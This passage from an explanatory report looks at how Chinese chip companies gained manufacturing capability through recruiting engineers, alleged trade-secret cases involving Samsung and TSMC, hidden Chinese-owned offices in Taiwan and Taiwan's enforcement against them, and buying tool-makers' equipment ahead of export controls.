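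Few start-ups have had so much experience on staff. Chiang had led TSMC's research and development for nine years. But HSMC ran out of money before it had a working fab. It had pledged its one advanced ASML lithography machine as security for a bank loan. It never produced a chip commercially, and in early 2021 it told its remaining employees to leave. Heise's *Taiwan* describes HSMC as bankrupt. Quanxin's project also stalled.

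HSMC's engineers never had a production line on which to use what they knew, so the company's failure doesn't show that they were of no use. It shows that a fab has to be financed and built before experienced engineers can contribute. A company like SMIC, with fabs already running and thousands of engineers for them to teach, could put a few dozen experienced people to work straight away.

### What moved from Samsung to CXMT

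The most detailed evidence of what engineers can take with them to a new employer comes from South Korean court cases. These cases concern memory chips rather than logic chips, but fabs for both use many of the same machines and methods. Prosecutors say that former Samsung employees took the company's 18 nm DRAM process to CXMT. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing it, according to Jacobs in *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China*.

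The cases centre on a process recipe plan, a document that lists the manufacturing steps in order, with the machine and conditions for each. The prosecution says CXMT had a separate plan, "Project Hefei", drawn up around August 2016 under its head of development, who had previously worked at Samsung. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, Project Hefei's schedule was to get Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and be making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

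Jeon, a former Samsung manager, testified at his appeal in September 2026 that CXMT's first version of the recipe was poor. He said the company quickly completed a recipe of 615 steps after Park, an engineer who had worked on Samsung's 18 nm process, joined, and that the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. Investigators found that Park had copied process information by hand into 12 pages of a notebook before leaving Samsung. This account comes from *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which draws on the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.

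If Jeon is right, CXMT already had experienced Samsung engineers but could not reconstruct the process until it had the notes. This suggests that for a process with hundreds of steps, memory and skill are a poor substitute for a written recipe. Most of the other defendants deny knowing the recipe was stolen and say the engineers built the process by pooling what they remembered. In 2018 CXMT ordered about 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, and Jeon's certainty rests partly on what he infers from that order. Jeon, who worked on equipment investment, testified that no company would order this way without a recipe it knew would work. He has also asked the court for leniency, which gives him a reason to cooperate.

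Prosecutors also found photographs of the recipe in a presentation file on a server while investigating another former Samsung manager, Kim, over a different leak in 2022. They say CXMT's materials matched Samsung's by 98.2%, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Two companies using the same machines to make the same kind of chip would normally have some similarities, but that could hardly explain such a close match.

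In April 2026 courts sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison and Kim, in a retrial, to six years and four months. The court that sentenced Jeon found that he had known about the leak and used the technology anyway, but it also doubted that Samsung had paid staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour. Park is on an Interpol wanted list and is thought to be in China, according to 채.

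Even with the recipe, CXMT had to install and tune its machines, train its staff and raise its yield. Prosecutors date its mass production of this generation of DRAM to 2023, about five years later than Project Hefei had planned. CXMT also needed investors who could wait. Wang and colleagues report that funds backed by the city of Hefei supplied about 80% of the money for the project's first phase, and that CXMT did not make an annual profit until 2025. They think neither the patents nor the people nor the money would have been enough alone.

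The opposite case is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company that planned to make DRAM with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports that UMC admitted stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, and that one employee had downloaded about 900 confidential files. An American court acquitted Fujian Jinhua. But BIS had already put the company on the Entity List in October 2018, and its plans for mass production stalled when American toolmakers withdrew.

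### How many engineers left, and for what pay

Nobody publishes a reliable count of the Taiwanese engineers who work for Chinese chipmakers. In the most widely quoted estimate, the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly put the number who had left for China at more than 3,000 in 2019. Nikkei reported that this was nearly a tenth of the roughly 40,000 engineers in Taiwan's chip research and development. The estimate doesn't separate engineers who had worked on advanced processes from those who had designed or made simpler chips, or show how many later returned.

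Information about pay is better, because some of it comes from company filings and court cases.

| Who | Employer | Reported pay | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former TSMC engineers | HSMC | Up to 2.5 times their total TSMC pay | 2020 |
| Liang Mong-song | SMIC | About $1.5 million a year, plus a home worth about 20 million yuan | 2020–21 |
| Chiang Shang-yi | SMIC | $670,000 a year fixed, plus an annual incentive | From December 2020 |
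| Jeon | CXMT | About 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) in total | Six years |
| Three members of a later development team | CXMT | 1.5–3 billion won each, or 3–5 times Samsung salaries | Four to six years |

CnTechPost (2020) reported Chiang's terms from a company announcement. Reuters reported Jeon's total from prosecutors in *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). The figure in the last row also comes from the prosecution.

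These sums are large for an engineer but small for a chipmaker. Hiring ten people at 3 billion won each would cost CXMT 30 billion won, about 2% of what Samsung spent to develop the 18 nm process. A Chinese company can outbid the old employer many times over and still save money if the recruits shorten development by even a few months. Matching the offers would be much harder for the old employer, which would have to raise pay for everyone a rival might want. The offers also appeal to older engineers whose careers at home are nearly over.

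### American staff after October 2022

The US persons rule is the only American measure aimed directly at people in Chinese fabs, and companies reacted to it within days. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that October. Many were born in China or Taiwan, studied and worked in the United States, and became citizens there. The Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop development work, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule.

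Most of these companies acted before BIS had explained exactly which jobs the rule covered. An American engineer who guessed wrong could face criminal penalties, so many employers and employees were cautious. Some people could avoid the restrictions by changing citizenship. Gerald Yin worked in Silicon Valley before founding the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. The company's earlier filings listed Yin as an American citizen, but its 2024 annual report listed Yin as Chinese.

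Chinese companies clearly lost some experienced people because of the rule, along with the American toolmakers' engineers who had been working in their fabs. The rule's effect on SMIC's progress is harder to see. Huawei's phone with the 7 nm processor went on sale less than a year after the rule took effect, but SMIC had developed most of the process earlier. SMIC's best-known recruits had come from Taiwanese and South Korean companies, and the rule doesn't stop most engineers there from moving.

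### How much of SMIC's progress came from hiring

The timing of SMIC's advance is evidence that Liang mattered a great deal. SMIC had machines, money and a large staff before 2017, but its most advanced process was still 28 nm. It reached 14 nm two years after Liang arrived and 7 nm about two years after that. Samsung had made a similar jump while Liang worked there. It is unlikely that both companies were about to speed up anyway when Liang joined.

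But SMIC had begun work on 14 nm before Liang came. In 2015 it set up a joint development company with Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm and imec, a Belgian research institute. SMIC reached volume production about four years after TSMC at 28 nm, about four years after TSMC's equivalent process at 14 nm, and about three years after TSMC at 7 nm. Under Liang, SMIC roughly kept pace with TSMC instead of rapidly closing the gap, and these dates don't reflect its lower output and yield. Keeping pace was still unusual, since UMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries both gave up on 7 nm in 2018.

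SMIC may also have learned from TSMC's 7 nm process without Liang's help. Analysts who took apart a SMIC chip in 2022 concluded that SMIC had probably copied N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process, according to Heise. Liang had left TSMC nine years before N7 went into production, so he could not have brought the process with him. If SMIC did copy it, the details must have come from more recent recruits, study of TSMC's chips, suppliers or some other source. Part of the resemblance may also come from the machines, because N7 uses immersion DUV without EUV, and SMIC, which also had to work without EUV, faced much the same problems.

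Hiring has not removed the limit set by equipment. In the December 2020 letter, Liang wrote that work on the main technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm had begun, but that full development was waiting for EUV machines, which never came. Skilled engineers can get more out of multi-pass printing on immersion DUV machines, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect. Former ASML employees are now helping Chinese companies try to build EUV machines, which is a slower way around the limit.

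Money explains why SMIC could continue when its competitors stopped. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm because it did not expect enough customers to pay for it, not because it lacked engineers. SMIC can spend far more than it earns. It made a profit of $685 million in 2025 and spent $774 million on research and development, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year, sees above-average sales growth for 2026*. It plans to invest about $8.1 billion in 2026, roughly as much as in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Kínai lesz a tigris a káoszban* (2026). The Big Fund, the Chinese state's main chip investment fund, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026, according to Cao's *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026).

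SMIC's own training is the hardest cause to measure, because its effect can't easily be separated from that of the hiring. Liang's 2,000 engineers did most of the work, and few of them can have come from TSMC or Samsung. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* puts the team that came with Liang at 200, which is difficult to confirm. Even if that is right, about nine in ten of the engineers came from elsewhere. Those who helped bring two nodes into production are now experienced process engineers and can teach the next group. Foreign recruits probably made the most difference in the first few years, when SMIC had few experienced engineers of its own. Taiwan's investigators began their main campaign against illegal recruiting only in December 2020, the month Liang wrote that the 7 nm process was ready.

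## Covert recruiting in Taiwan and Taiwan's response

Liang Mong-song and HSMC's engineers took jobs in China, but many Taiwanese engineers would rather not leave their homes and families. A Chinese company could therefore recruit more of them by offering jobs in Taiwan. Taiwanese law makes it hard for Chinese chip companies to open offices there, and Taiwanese investigators say many have done so in secret.

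### Why a Chinese chip company cannot simply open an office

China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Taiwanese law treats Chinese companies separately from foreign ones. The main statute, the Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area (the Cross-Strait Act), bars Chinese companies from doing business or opening a branch or office in Taiwan without government approval. The restriction also covers companies elsewhere that Chinese businesses have invested in, according to Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan* (2026). Hiring local staff counts as doing business, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Taiwan probes Chinese chipmaker SMIC for allegedly poaching staff* (2025).

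Chinese chip companies have particular difficulty getting approval to invest in Taiwan. Taiwan prohibits Chinese investment in some parts of the industry, including chip design, and reviews it in others, such as packaging, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*. A company with an approved office still needs separate permission from the economics ministry to recruit research staff. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that Fuzhou Sinoregal, which had registered legally under another name, allegedly avoided this requirement from 2016 by paying a Taiwanese firm to hire researchers for it.

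Operating without approval carries penalties of up to three years in prison and fines from NT$120,000 to nearly NT$25 million (about $750,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*. Until 2019, the maximum fine for unapproved Chinese investment was NT$600,000.

### How companies hide their Chinese owners

In March 2025, the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry, which handles illegal recruiting and economic espionage, said it suspected SMIC itself of setting up a Taiwanese subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company and tried to hire engineers (Blanchard, 2025, *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). The subsidiary operated in Hsinchu county, next to the city where TSMC has its headquarters.

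Heise reports that SMIC allegedly opened a company in Samoa, which then set up the Taiwanese subsidiary as a foreign investment. Anyone who looked up the subsidiary's owner would have found a Samoan business, so officials might not have noticed that SMIC needed approval. SMIC still needed it because the Cross-Strait Act also covers companies that Chinese businesses own elsewhere.

The bureau gave few other details, so it is unclear how many engineers the subsidiary hired or what they had worked on. SMIC did not respond to reporters' requests for comment. The allegation is unproven, but it fits a method that prosecutors have documented more fully in other cases.

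Much of the public information about those cases comes from Kinling Lo's *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs*, a Rest of World magazine investigation summarised in *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026). Cheng Lun Huang, a senior Hsinchu prosecutor, told Lo that Chinese companies register as businesses from other countries or put a non-Chinese person's name on the filing. Gongjin Electronics, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, allegedly did both. Prosecutors said it first applied openly, but Taiwan refused because of its alleged ties to the Chinese military. They said it then applied as a foreign investor with a Japanese citizen as its representative, while its operating money still came from China.

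Hong Kong and Singapore can serve the same purpose as Samoa. The bureau suspects the chip designer Cista of opening its Taiwanese office through a Hong Kong company, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Clounix, which designs networking chips, allegedly posed as a Taiwanese company, then transferred its shares to look Singaporean, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan raids target Chinese firms in tech espionage probe* (2025).

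Other companies have allegedly operated through firms with Taiwanese owners. Prosecutors say that the toolmaker Naura had sold and serviced equipment in Taiwan illegally since 2016 and began using a company owned by a Taiwanese citizen named Wang in 2019. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that by 2023 Naura had moved 26 engineers from its own Taiwan office to Wang's company, which it funded through payments labelled as agency fees. In an earlier case, the head of the Taiwan branch of Goke Microelectronics, a chip designer, arranged for a local company, Ruikuan, to act as Goke's front. The accountants who registered Ruikuan in 2017 did not know what it was for, and the city government approved the application, according to a court ruling described by the Taipei Times (2024). The Chinese state's Big Fund had backed Goke with about 400 million yuan, according to the same ruling.

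Some companies allegedly rent an office without registering it. In May 2026, prosecutors charged Kidder Shen, a sales director at the Chinese chip designer Novosense, with running an unapproved office in Taipei. Shen had hired four former colleagues from the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. Focus Taiwan reported that Novosense did not enrol them in the standard employee insurance scheme, and that staffing firms in Singapore and Hong Kong paid them in US dollars. Taiwanese payroll records would therefore have shown no sign of Novosense.

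Hidden offices can operate for many years. SETN reported in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged the people behind a company that had allegedly worked for 16 years for MacMic, a Chinese maker of power chips. Prosecutors also say that a software research office for the phone maker OnePlus had operated since 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers.

Engineers do not always know who employs them. Edwards describes a chip designer who joined Blue Ocean Smart System in Hsinchu in 2020, believing it was an American company. The job paid $120,000 a year, about double the industry average in Taiwan. But the designer never spoke to an American colleague, and handed over code and chip designs in weekly meetings where everyone else was in Nanjing, China. Investigators raided the office in August 2021 and alleged that it was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed from Blue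 Ocean's by one character.

Blue Ocean's work could be done almost entirely on computers and sent to Nanjing within seconds. A foundry would get less from such an office, because process engineers need a fab to run wafers. If SMIC did run the Samoan company, it probably used the company mainly to find people willing to move to China, or for supporting work such as circuit layouts and simulations.

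Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US Defense Department official who tracked Chinese economic espionage, told Lo that the chip industry's use of hidden offices appeared to be more specific to Taiwan. Taiwan's approval rules are a likely reason, since companies that can't open an office under their own name have more need of a front.

### What the companies say

Most of the companies have said nothing in public. One exception is VeriSilicon. Investigators raided its Taiwanese subsidiary in 2022, and the company's founder, Wayne Dai, told Chinese media that the office did only sales work and had never employed engineers or operated chip-testing equipment.

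Some of the accused staff have also denied wrongdoing. Lin Chiu-pei, an employee of the Chinese company QST, had an office inside the Taiwanese firm Jui Chi. Lin told prosecutors that QST did business with Jui Chi and that the office made it easier to work with its engineers. Prosecutors rejected this explanation because Lin and two others regularly reported to QST on Jui Chi's operations and asked QST to approve Jui Chi's recruitment and work records, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The requests for approval were stronger evidence than the shared office, because an ordinary supplier would have no reason to ask a customer's permission to hire someone.

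In 2022 a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office called the raids politically motivated and accused Taiwan's ruling party of "smearing and intimidating" mainland companies. Hui He, who leads research on China's chip industry at the consultancy Omdia, told Lo that Chinese companies hired in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States because they needed products and markets, and that many Western and Taiwanese chip companies still hire people in China. TSMC, for example, has a fab in Nanjing. But foreign companies in China generally operate under their own names, while the Taiwanese charges concern businesses that allegedly hid their owners.

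### The raids from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the Investigation Bureau started a special operation against hidden Chinese companies and assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to it. The campaign seems to have peaked in 2021, when the bureau raided 100 companies. Since then, the bureau has announced large coordinated raids about twice a year. Wccftech's *Taiwan Is Now Investigating Over A Dozen China-Based Companies* gives figures for the raids in summer 2025, and Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* gives figures for those in March 2026.

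| Period | Investigators | Places searched | People questioned | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–27 March 2025 | More than 180 | 34 | 90 | 11 |
| July–August 2025 | 300 | 70 | 120 | 16 |
| 16–25 March 2026 | More than 185 | 49 | 90 | 11 |
| 13 July–4 August 2026 | 330 | 64 | 114 | 17 |

The bureau announces these figures when it raids the companies, usually long before anyone is charged. After the raids of summer 2025, an investigator told AFP that no one had been charged yet and that the bureau opened 25 to 30 such investigations a year, according to Space Daily. Prosecutors charged the sales director of Novosense, one of the companies raided, about nine months after the raid.

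The companies vary in how much they could help China make advanced chips. SMIC, from the March 2025 round, has the most obvious connection. The toolmaker ACM Research Shanghai, named in August 2026, matters because Chinese fabs need substitutes for foreign machines. In 2024, the bureau said that Naura's Taiwan branch recruited engineers and that Naura's main customers included SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, according to the Taipei Times (2024). But the March 2026 list included Anker, which makes phone chargers, and the summer 2026 list included a battery maker and a carbon-fibre company.

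A Chinese toolmaker's unapproved office in Taiwan may do routine work. In August 2026, prosecutors charged two managers of Circuit Fabology Microelectronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines for circuit boards and chip packaging. UDN's *中企「芯碁微裝」在台設據點 2主管涉非法營業挖角* reports that they ran an unapproved office in Taoyuan that handled sales and after-sales service, and recruited four engineers for it. Prosecutors did not charge them with taking anyone's technology.

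The March 2026 raids also included the chip designer SG Micro. Prosecutors say it hid its Chinese funding and recruited from companies in Hsinchu and central Taiwan (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026, *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching*). They warned Taiwanese engineers not to be tempted by promises of high pay in China, although taking a job there is not in itself a crime.

### How often the cases end in conviction

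The bureau told Lo that over six years it had completed 166 investigations of technology businesses suspected of hiding Chinese ties. Lo found court records for 36 of them, all of which had ended in convictions for doing business without approval. In 33 of those cases, the company did research and development or designed chips.

The known convictions account for just over a fifth of the investigations, but the true share is higher. Cases enter the public record only when a court rules, so recent charges are missing. Prosecutors also drop some cases. The Hsinchu prosecutors' office, which handles more of these cases than any other, charges someone in about 70% of its investigations into illegal Chinese businesses. Courts seem to convict most of those who reach trial, since Lo would also have found judgments for acquittals.

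Prosecutors can prove these cases relatively easily because they mostly need to show that the company was Chinese and had no approval. Trade secret theft is much harder to prove, and Huang's office charges someone in only about 20% of those investigations. A conviction for running an unapproved business therefore does not prove that any secret technology went to China.

One of the best-known convictions concerned the phone maker Xiaomi. Prosecutors alleged that in 2019 one of its co-founders told two former executives to set up a separate smartphone chip business in Taiwan. The two executives recruited more than two dozen engineers, and a Xiaomi subsidiary in Beijing paid the costs. A court convicted both in 2024. Xiaomi has not responded publicly to the allegations.

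Sentences in such cases cannot exceed three years. In October 2026, prosecutors sought 18 months for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip company, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026). People convicted of taking advanced chip technology can face much longer sentences.

### The law on economic espionage

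In 2022 Taiwan tightened the Cross-Strait Act and added economic espionage to its National Security Act. Stealing or transferring designated "national core key technologies" without permission now carries up to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3.1 million). In the last week of May 2022, just after the legislature passed the changes, investigators raided ten companies suspected of Chinese ties, according to *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (Cheng and Grimes, 2022).

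The government decides which technologies the offence covers. In chip manufacturing, it covers processes more advanced than 14 nm, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). That includes TSMC's 7 nm process but not its 28 nm process. An engineer who steals secrets about an older process can still face charges under the Trade Secrets Act. The threshold is roughly the same as the one in the American rules, so Taiwan's heaviest penalties apply to the processes that the United States most wants to keep from China.

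The 2022 changes also require people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before they visit China, and the requirement can last for up to three years after the work ends. Because it depends on government funding, an engineer on a project that TSMC pays for itself can generally travel to China without approval.

### The TSMC 2 nm case

The heaviest known sentence under the new offence came in a case involving a Japanese company, Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC, then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about TSMC's 2 nm process, the most advanced in the world, including details of its etching equipment. Someone who knows exactly how TSMC uses an etching machine can adjust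 a competing machine to suit the process. Prosecutors said the aim was to win more of TSMC's orders for Tokyo Electron.

TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities in July 2025. On 27 April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced offenders to up to 10 years for spying on the company (Taipei Times, *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC*, 2026).

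| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC employee | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Company | NT$150 million fine |

Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko, so the court was much more lenient than they wanted with the engineers who supplied the information. It was harsher on Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which it fined NT$150 million when prosecutors had sought NT$120 million. Prosecutors said the company had failed to supervise Chen Li-ming properly, and investigators found that its cloud storage still contained TSMC's secrets. The court allowed the company to avoid the fine by paying NT$100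 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh on 30 July 2026, making their sentences final.

The reported charges named no Chinese recipient. Toolmakers serve competing fabs, and Tokyo Electron sells machines to China, so information leaked to it could in principle reach Chinese customers. The company said it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties. The verdict shows that Taiwanese courts will impose long sentences to protect advanced processes, regardless of who benefits from a leak, but it isn't evidence that China obtained the 2 nm process.

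### Attempts to take secrets to China

On 20 July 2026, Taiwan brought its first case over an attempt to move core chip technology to China. Prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager named Chen, who is not one of the defendants in the 2 nm case, and asked for seven years in prison. They say Chen and a partner from Hong Kong planned to set up a company in China, CSMAC, to analyse chip materials. Chen allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents, some about core technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*.

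The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China* reports that Chen allegedly took the documents home to study in order to prove expertise to Chinese backers and technical experts. The partners also planned to recruit Taiwanese engineers, who would pass technology to the new company. TSMC discovered the copying and recovered all the documents, so prosecutors allege an attempt rather than a successful transfer.

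This case has a more direct link to Chinese intelligence than most recruiting cases through the partner, whom Herald Business names as Ding Xiaohu. Prosecutors had already charged Ding with espionage. He allegedly visited Taiwan from 2018 on the instructions of a department of China's Central Military Commission to recruit military personnel and others. Investigators found leads to Chen while working on that case. Ding died in detention in February 2026, two months before the court was due to sentence him.

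Reports differ on how many people prosecutors charged. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026), from the trade publication Digitimes, gives the number as four, all former TSMC employees. One is more likely, because the other three reports describe one defendant and one requested sentence, and two of them draw directly on what prosecutors said.

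In August 2026, prosecutors alleged a similar motive when they charged a former senior engineer at Nanya, Taiwan's largest DRAM maker, with secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data*, 2026). They did not accuse the engineer of passing it on. Two decades earlier, TSMC had claimed that SMIC expected recruits to arrive with "presents". In the newer cases, nobody is said to have demanded the documents, but applicants may take secrets without being asked if they expect a better offer in return.

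### Export controls on Huawei and SMIC

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need government approval to supply them with controlled goods. TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025) suggested the decision could restrict the two companies' access to Taiwanese materials, equipment, chip design tools and packaging. It also warned that the controls might speed up the development of Chinese substitutes.

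The listing gave Taiwan its own legal basis for restrictions that had largely depended on American rules. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of those rules, although TSMC-made chips later turned up in Huawei's AI processors. The listing probably matters most for smaller suppliers of chemicals, parts and services, which attract less attention from Washington.

Taiwan's criminal law on exports is weaker than its law on trade secrets. Breaking American export rules is not a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act provides prison terms for sending listed goods to restricted areas without a permit. For this purpose, however, it treats China as a restricted area only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*. Someone who smuggles an AI chip to China therefore can't be imprisoned for the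 export itself, as someone who smuggles an etching machine could be.

Prosecutors get around this by charging people for the lies they told in the process. In August 2026 they charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. The group had ordered 130 servers, claiming it would use them in Taiwan, but 74 reached Chinese customers, some of them through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs stopped the other 56. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* reports that the main charges were breach of trust and forgery. In October, prosecutors brought fraud, forgery and money-laundering charges against ten people who had allegedly used a Taiwanese defence institute's name to buy American radar and electronic warfare chips for China.

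These charges apply only if someone deceived a supplier or falsified a document, so an exporter who told the truth to a willing seller might commit neither offence. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), the server investigation renewed calls for Taiwan to criminalise exporting advanced AI chips to China.

### Deterrence and the freedom to change jobs

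An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that the penalties for illegal recruiting were too light to deter Chinese companies. The figures support this, at least for large companies. If a hidden office employed 70 engineers, as the one linked to OnePlus allegedly did, and paid each the $120,000 that Blue Ocean offered, its salaries would cost $8.4 million a year, about 11 times the maximum fine. Prison is a stronger threat, but mainly to the people who run the office in Taiwan, because the executives who order it can stay in China. Taiwan issued a warrant for OnePlus's founder, Pete Lau, but is unlikely to arrest anyone who stays away from the island.

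Investigators have pursued some companies more than once. A court had ruled on Goke's front company by April 2024, but the bureau named Goke again in the raids of summer 2026. Shenzhen Torey Microelectronics, accused in March 2025 of running unapproved offices in Tainan and Hsinchu, was also on the 2026 list. The new allegations may concern old conduct, and neither company has been shown to have resumed it.

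The number of raids can't show whether illegal recruiting is rising or falling, because it depends partly on how hard investigators look. Hui He believes recruitment of Taiwanese engineers has slowed in the last three to five years, partly because of stricter rules in Taiwan and the United States and partly because China has trained more engineers of its own. If China's training of engineers is the more important reason, tougher enforcement now would help Taiwan less than it would have in 2017, when SMIC was still short of experienced process engineers. But Taiwan's National Security Bureau said in its 2026 report that China still uses indirect channels to recruit talent and acquire technology, according to The Decoder.

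Stricter rules would also lower engineers' pay. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip design company MicroIP, told Lo that Chinese companies often offered five times the local salary and later as much as ten times. A ban on accepting such offers would protect Taiwanese employers partly by removing a competitor for their staff, and it would punish engineers who took no secrets with them. Taiwan has mostly avoided this by criminalizing the hidden business or the theft rather than taking the job.

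The distinction is less reassuring to the engineers whom investigators call in for questioning. Vincent Huang, a lawyer who has represented more than a dozen of them, said that some struggled to prove they had no way of knowing who funded their employer. The designer at Blue Ocean later turned down a job at another small company because its background was unclear. The raids are meant to encourage such caution, but it also makes hiring harder for legitimate start-ups.

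A public register of technology companies' ultimate owners could help engineers check an employer before accepting a job. It would work only if officials verified the entries, because the front companies already rely on false or incomplete filings. Better pay and promotion prospects in Taiwan would reduce the appeal of Chinese offers without limiting anyone's choices, though no Taiwanese employer could match a tenfold salary for more than a few people.

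Taiwan's approach still leaves the most direct route open. An engineer with no government-funded core technology work, no active non-compete agreement and no confidential documents can leave TSMC for a job at SMIC in Shanghai. If SMIC recruited the engineer from China without an unapproved business or intermediary in Taiwan, the Cross-Strait Act's ban on such businesses would not apply either. Taiwan could close this route only by restricting where its citizens may work, and a broad restriction would affect many engineers whose skills would make little difference to China's most advanced fabs.

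## Buying equipment the rules still allow

Engineers who move to a Chinese fab need machines, and foreign toolmakers have sold most of those machines to China legally. Chinese companies order machines before a restriction takes effect. When American firms may not sell them a machine, they buy one from a Dutch or Japanese firm. They also order through new companies that are not yet on any US restriction list, and they buy machines for an older process at a site that can also run an advanced one. One purchase can combine several of these methods.

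### The Select Committee's investigation

Toolmakers publish their total sales to China but rarely name the customers. The best figures on who bought the machines come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 7 October 2025. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of fiscal 2025. It assumed the companies' figures were accurate. The combined totals are approximate because the companies' fiscal years end at different times.

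The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not allege that any of the five companies broke American, Dutch or Japanese law. All five told the committee that they complied with the export controls or had procedures to ensure that they did.

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the companies earned $38 billion from chip facilities in China in fiscal 2024. This was 39% of their combined worldwide revenue and 66% more than they earned from China in fiscal 2022, when China accounted for about 25% of their revenue. The total covers services as well as machines, and it appears to include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. Businesses majority-owned by the Chinese state accounted for 69% of the 2024 total.

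The committee also calculated how much of the money came from what it calls restricted companies. These are companies on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, or a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. The Treasury and Defense lists don't by themselves prevent a toolmaker from shipping a machine.

Four toolmakers earned 45% of their China revenue in fiscal 2022–24 from companies that were under restriction by February 2025. The figure excludes Applied Materials, which supplied its data in a different form. Many of the buyers were restricted only after they had bought the machines, so less than 45% of the revenue came from companies that were already restricted at the time of sale.

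Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the toolmakers in 2022–24. Two were SMIC's Beijing business and the memory maker YMTC. The other three, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were much less well known, and BIS did not add them to the Entity List until December 2024.

### Buying before a rule takes effect

Governments often announce an export restriction weeks or months before it starts, and may negotiate with allies for much longer. Buyers can use that time to stock up on machines, which they can keep once the rule takes effect.

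From September 2023, the Dutch government required ASML to get a licence to export its NXT:2000i and more capable immersion machines. Shen reports in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* that China imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography equipment in the first seven months of that year. This exceeded the $2.36 billion ASML had projected for the whole year. In the third quarter of 2023, China supplied 46% of ASML's revenue and 48% of Lam Research's. SemiWiki reported that Chinese companies were buying more equipment than they needed for current or near-term production.

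ASML instead attributed the surge to a backlog of Chinese orders. In its 2023 annual report, quoted by TechPowerUp news editor T0@st, ASML wrote that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because world demand exceeded supply. ASML could fill the Chinese orders in 2023 because other customers postponed deliveries. Some of the toolmakers gave the Select Committee the same explanation for their higher sales to China in 2023 and 2024.

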